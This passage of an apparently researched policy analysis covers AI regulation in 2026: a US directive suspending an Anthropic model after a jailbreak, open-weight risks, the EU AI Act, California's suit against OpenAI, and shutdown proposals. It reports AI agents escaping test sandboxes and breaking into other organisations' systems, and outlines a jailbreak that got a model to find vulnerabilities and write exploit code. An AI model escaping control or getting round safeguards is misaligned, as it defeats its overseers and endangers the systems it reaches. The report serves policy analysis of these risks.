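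The department lifted the directive's controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the previous two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Organisations outside the United States still lacked the less restricted version of Anthropic's strongest model in September, but by then this was because Anthropic was expanding access in coordination with the government, rather than because of the directive.

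Amazon's researchers had found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI.

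If those results are right, the directive did little to keep hackers from gaining a new ability. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the tests. Anthropic also says CAISI researchers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

The officials still have a reasonable defence. On 12 June, they could not be sure that a method that revealed minor flaws would not also reveal serious ones, and a mistaken shutdown of a hosted model is reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. However, this argument better supports a pause of a few days for experts to check the evidence than 19 days without the model. It also does not explain why the directive depended on nationality, which could have let a criminal in Ohio keep access while a hospital's security engineer in Toronto lost it.

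Such an order also puts users' privacy at risk. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. If they do, millions of people might have to show a passport to use a chatbot, and the records would be valuable to identity thieves.

Anthropic added a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. By September, the company had decided to let the public use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits. This permitted much of what had led to a worldwide shutdown in June. After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Such a scale might have prevented some of the disruption,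 because the technique would have scored low on how much ability it gave an attacker.

### What changes when the weights are public

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid most of these problems. They choose which filters to use, the developer never sees their messages, and no export order can turn the model off. For the same reasons, the developer can't monitor misuse, close an attacker's account, withdraw the model or keep its safeguards in place.

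There may be little time to fix safeguards before a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot was only days away from publishing Kimi K3's weights when British and American government testers reported that the model's safeguards were failing. If Moonshot had only hosted the model, it could have strengthened the safeguards after release.

Supporters of openness argue that it helps research, competition and independent checking. A university team with the weights can alter a model and examine its internal activity, which few companies allow on their hosted models. A business can change suppliers or run the model itself, so a small group of companies can't dictate what it pays or cut it off. Outsiders can repeat a test on the same model years later, whereas a company may change or retire a hosted model. The June directive from Washington strengthened the argument about dependence when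 it caused every Fable 5 customer to lose access overnight.

Developers could provide some of these benefits without publishing weights, for example by letting approved researchers examine a model inside a secure computing environment. This would not help competition, and it would be a poor substitute for independent checking because developers would choose the researchers and could end their access.

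The danger of an open model depends largely on what it adds to the tools people already have. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks. That was sensible for the models of the time, but models have since become much better at hacking and biology.

The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the strongest open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven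 months behind in cybersecurity.

Restricting a closed model can delay misuse only until open models catch up. If the gap in cybersecurity also applied to Mythos, an open model with similar hacking skills would have appeared by about November 2026, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The restriction would still have been worthwhile if defenders had used those months to repair their systems. The gap depends partly on distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic warns that distillers may release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards, and it has made Fable 5.1 harder to distill, which will require some honest customers to change their software.

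### How the law treats open weights

The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

| Duty of the developer | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Applies | Applies |
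| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Does not apply | Applies |

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires very large companies to obtain separate permission. The developer also may not charge for the model.

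The exemptions are a reasonable attempt to spare small projects without excusing the most powerful models. But the systemic-risk duties depend on a degree of control that developers lose once they release an open model. A developer can evaluate the model before release, but may never hear of a serious incident on someone else's computer. The Commission can order a recall, but that would not delete copies people have already downloaded.

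The guidelines generally treat someone who modifies an open model as the developer of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Someone could therefore remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that amount and share the result without taking on the duties of a general-purpose model developer.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no general exemption for open weights. California's SB 53 defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must also publish a report on the model. Large developers must also follow their own safety frameworks. But SB 53's provisions on protecting weights cover only unreleased weights, and none of the three laws bans publishing a model that fails a safety test. Open models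 trained with fewer than 10^26 operations fall outside all three laws, regardless of their capabilities.

Lawmakers could improve these rules without banning open models. Before publishing the weights of a very capable model, a developer could have independent testers try to remove its safeguards and then measure what it can do, because an attacker would use the model without safeguards. If the model offered little beyond existing open models, the developer could release it immediately. If it offered much more, the developer could first provide it as a hosted service for several months while defenders fixed their systems. In biology, where defences may take years to develop, the developer could filter dangerous material out of the training data or withhold the weights for longer.

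A delay like this would slow down researchers and smaller companies, and it would work poorly if developers in other countries ignored it. But it should apply to very few models, and developers cannot take back a model once they have published it.

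## Who enforces the rules, and what happens when they overlap?

In the EU, one office can demand a developer's files, examine its models and order it to withdraw them, while in the American states an attorney general has to sue to enforce the rules. By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine under the EU's rules on general-purpose models or under any of the three state laws on frontier models. The most important case so far, California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, relies on much older laws.

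### Who can act, and with what powers

| Framework | Who enforces it | Main powers | Maximum penalty | Public action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections or a recall, impose fines | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Requests for information; no fine |
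| EU AI Act, banned practices and high-risk systems | Mostly national authorities | Inspect, order corrections or withdrawal, impose fines | €35 million or 7 percent for banned practices; €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches | High-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | Sue large developers for penalties | $1 million per violation | No penalty announced |
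| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general; a state office makes detailed rules | Sue large developers for penalties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Attorney general | Sue large developers for penalties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Investigate, order a company to stop or correct a violation, impose fines | 30 million won, about $20,000 | None; the ministry promised at least a year without fines |

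European fines rise with a company's turnover. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million, while a single violation in California costs at most $1 million, whatever the developer's turnover. Korea's maximum fine would barely affect a frontier developer, so the ministry's power to order changes matters much more there.

### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes that he had found the office very cooperative until then, but that the requests showed it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about testing, risk reduction and security.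 It also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on a model.

In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had reached the internet during tests and broken into other organisations' systems, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or slip into January. Neither company had commented publicly.

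These cases would test how much the EU can do about models that a developer uses only internally. The act exempts research done before a model reaches the market, and that exemption may cover the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The attack took place in July, when the duties on developers already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. OpenAI could therefore contest a fine on at least these two grounds.

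The office's capacity is another concern. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began. That may be enough for a few thorough investigations, but not for continuous checks on every developer. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. National governments are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact for supervising the market. Someone with a complaint about a hiring tool may therefore have to rely on an authority that has barely been set up.

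### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI the next month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs a whole community), but not SB 53.

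Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so officials needed an investigation to learn this number.

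OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

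Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. That would affect the company much more than a $1 million penalty under SB 53. But unfair competition and nuisance laws contain no standard for testing AI, so a judge would have to hear each side's experts and decide what makes a sandbox safe. The case could take years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models, and probably the sandbox, long before it ends.

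### Do self-written promises bind?

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and a dispute over this duty arose about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

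The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The group argued that OpenAI had promised safeguards against misconduct by models with High cyber capability, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. It found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI denied any violation. The company reads its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the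 meaning in the safety report released with the model.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that a company should clarify an unclear rule before the release.

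The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, no penalty, lawsuit or official finding on the complaint has become public, so nobody outside the state government knows whether officials rejected it, are still examining it or never took it up.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company treated two uncertainties differently. It could not tell whether the model had reached High in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model had. It also had no definitive way to measure autonomy, but it assumed the model fell short, which spared the company the additional safeguards. A framework should state in advance what the company will do when a test is inconclusive. Otherwise, the company can choose the more convenient answer each time.

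The dispute suggests that a safety promise does little to bind a developer that both writes and interprets it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks. Judges may also hesitate to punish a company for breaking an unclear promise. Legislators could add the rule, and could also require a developer to publish any new interpretation some weeks before it releases a model that depends on it. Either change would give developers a reason to write clearly.

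### Two developers, four sets of rules

Overlapping laws affect developers unevenly. Suppose two companies offer closed models in the EU and all three states in 2028, when the states' main duties apply, and both have signed the EU's Code of Practice. Developer A has $600 million in annual revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Developer B has $200 million in annual revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

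A exceeds every threshold for computation and revenue, so it has the full set of duties everywhere. B's model used five times the EU's computation threshold for systemic risk but only half the states' threshold. B therefore has nearly all of A's duties in the EU but none under the three state laws.

| Document or duty | Where A owes it | Where B owes it | Can one version serve every regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
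| Safety framework | EU, California, New York, Illinois | EU | Largely, if A writes it to the strictest standard |
| Report on a new model | EU, California, New York, Illinois | EU | One base document, with a much fuller version for the AI Office |
| Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | EU | EU | Only the EU requires the full set |
| Incident reports | EU, California, New York, Illinois | EU | No, because definitions, deadlines and recipients differ |
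| Summaries of risks from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | Nowhere | Mostly, if A sends them every three months |
| Filing on ownership and business details | New York, Illinois | Nowhere | The same facts, but separate filings |
| Independent audit of compliance | Illinois | Nowhere | Only Illinois requires it |

If B's next model used 2 × 10^26 operations, B would become a frontier developer under the state laws. It would have to publish a basic report on the model and report critical incidents. But with $200 million in revenue, it still would not have to publish a safety framework, even if its model were as capable as A's.

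A developer subject to EU, New York and California rules can save work by writing one safety framework that covers the EU's wider range of risks in the detail New York requires. The AI Office would receive the full text, and the public would get a redacted version. However, the developer's lawyers might advise against publishing so much, because the state laws require a developer to follow the framework it publishes. A commitment written to satisfy the EU could therefore lead to a penalty in California. The developer could avoid this by publishing a less detailed American framework and giving the AI Office a fuller one in confidence, so the overlap may reduce what the public learns.

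Incident reports are harder to combine. If someone stole A's model weights and nobody was hurt, A would have to tell the AI Office within days but would not have to report it to the states. If an escaped model injured someone, A would have to notify the AI Office and all three states, and it would have much less time to do so in New York and Illinois than in California. A could reuse its account of the facts, but it would need lawyers to check each definition during an emergency. A shared form and a single deadline would remove much of this burden without weakening any of the laws.

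### The federal draft and preemption

The draft Great American AI Act would address overlapping rules within the United States through preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. For three years, states could not pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft defines development broadly, as what a developer does or directs before deploying a model. The main federal duties on frontier developers would also expire after three years, so Congress would have to renew them or leave the matter to the states again.

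The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would lose much or all of their force. California's AB 2013 on training data and part of another California law on marking AI-made content would too, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. States would keep their laws on how companies offer and use AI, such as rules for chatbots, and laws that apply to every business. Bonta could probably still bring his suit over unfair competition and public nuisance, because the laws it relies on aren't specifically about AI. State attorneys general could also enforce the new federal standards.

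The line between development and use is less clear than the draft implies. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires changes to how a company trains or tests its model before release. A developer would call this a rule about development, even though the state would call it a rule about chatbots. Rules on internal use are also vulnerable, because a developer could argue that it has not yet deployed a model that only its own staff can use, like the ones that escaped in 2026.

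The federal duties would be stricter than the state laws in some ways and weaker in others. A critical safety incident would not have to cause actual harm, so an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face would probably count if the models were large enough. But the definition leaves out deception by a model, and developers would have 15 days to report, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Each day of a violation could bring a separate penalty of up to $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this might be more lenient than the state laws, which don't clearly limit the total for one day. But for a single breach lasting a month, the draft's maximum of about $30 million is much clearer than anything in the state laws.

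Supporters argue that the risks cross state borders and people's protection should not depend on where they live. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warning that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would hold American companies back against China. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, replies that the bill would turn the current minimum into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new harms. NetChoice, an industry trade group, generally supports the effort but calls the audit rules "aggressive" and worries about developers' trade secrets.

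The patchwork argument is weak for the current frontier laws. Only three states have such laws, and the laws share most of their definitions, so Developer A could meet most of its duties with one set of documents. The argument would be stronger if California passed much stricter rules and other states chose different ones. Even then, Congress could set a national minimum and a single reporting system while letting states demand more. Three years is a long time to prevent states from acting on a technology that changes every few months.

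The draft's prospects are uncertain. Its sponsors released it only for comment, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader proposal, which would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, from a budget bill. In December, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reported that nobody had formally introduced the draft. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and the draft will not displace any state law unless Congress enacts it.

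### Beyond disclosure

While Congress considered limiting state regulation of AI, the Governor of California released recommendations on 18 November that would end the state's reliance on company-written rules. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified ways of shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

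On 7 December, legislators introduced bills to carry out these ideas. AB 1 (the ASSURE Act) would amend SB 53. Developers would have to assess severe dangers, including recursive self-improvement, before they used a model internally or released it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest companies, so a developer could no longer choose who checks it. California's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the computation threshold to 10^25 operations, which would bring Developer B's model within the law.

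SB 27 concerns the speed of AI development. Developers would publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power between research, serving customers and reducing risk. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the use of a new model to automate AI research. Bonta is sponsoring both bills. Governor Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign them.

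Mowshowitz supports both bills but says he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year ago, because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk is worth taking because AI could begin improving itself so soon. He also reports that Roon, a well-known commentator on AI, likes AB 1 but worries about limits based on fractions of computing power. A company allowed to spend 40 percent of its computing power on research could double that research, without breaking the rule, by doubling its total computing power. It could also describe research as customer service. Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to allow absolute limits too, which would close the first loophole but require officials to decide how fast a whole industry should advance.

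A shutdown power raises different problems. The June directive against Anthropic showed how much damage a badly designed order can do, and no order can recall model weights that have already been copied. But some accidents may leave no time for a lawsuit, so the power seems justified if officials must publish their reasons, hear the company within days and let the order lapse unless a judge extends it.

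Federal preemption would threaten both bills. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling development. A developer that disliked AB 1 would then have a strong reason to support the federal draft, even though the draft requires audits twice a year.

Microsoft wants governments to test the most advanced models before release and to require this testing by law. Governments would set the standards and make the final decision, but build on methods the industry already uses. They would also limit AI research more strictly as it became more autonomous. For systems whose failure could do great damage, Microsoft proposes a "safety brake" outside the model that could pause, isolate or stop it. Governments would recognise each other's test results where their methods were equivalent, so that the same test need not be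 repeated in every country.

*Guardrails for growth*, a report by Britain's House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also calls for going beyond disclosure. Mandatory testing would need a new law, because AISI can test unreleased models only with their developers' consent.

Critics of mandatory testing fear that it would become a licensing system, in which a slow or politically motivated agency could hold back a competitor's product. Under Microsoft's plan, standards built on the industry's own methods may also suit the companies that developed them. These dangers are real, but developers already face some of them under the supposedly voluntary American system, which has no published criteria or right of appeal. A statute could limit the government's power by setting a deadline for each test, requiring written reasons for any refusal and allowing a quick appeal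 to a court. It would also have to fund enough testers to examine each model properly before the deadline.
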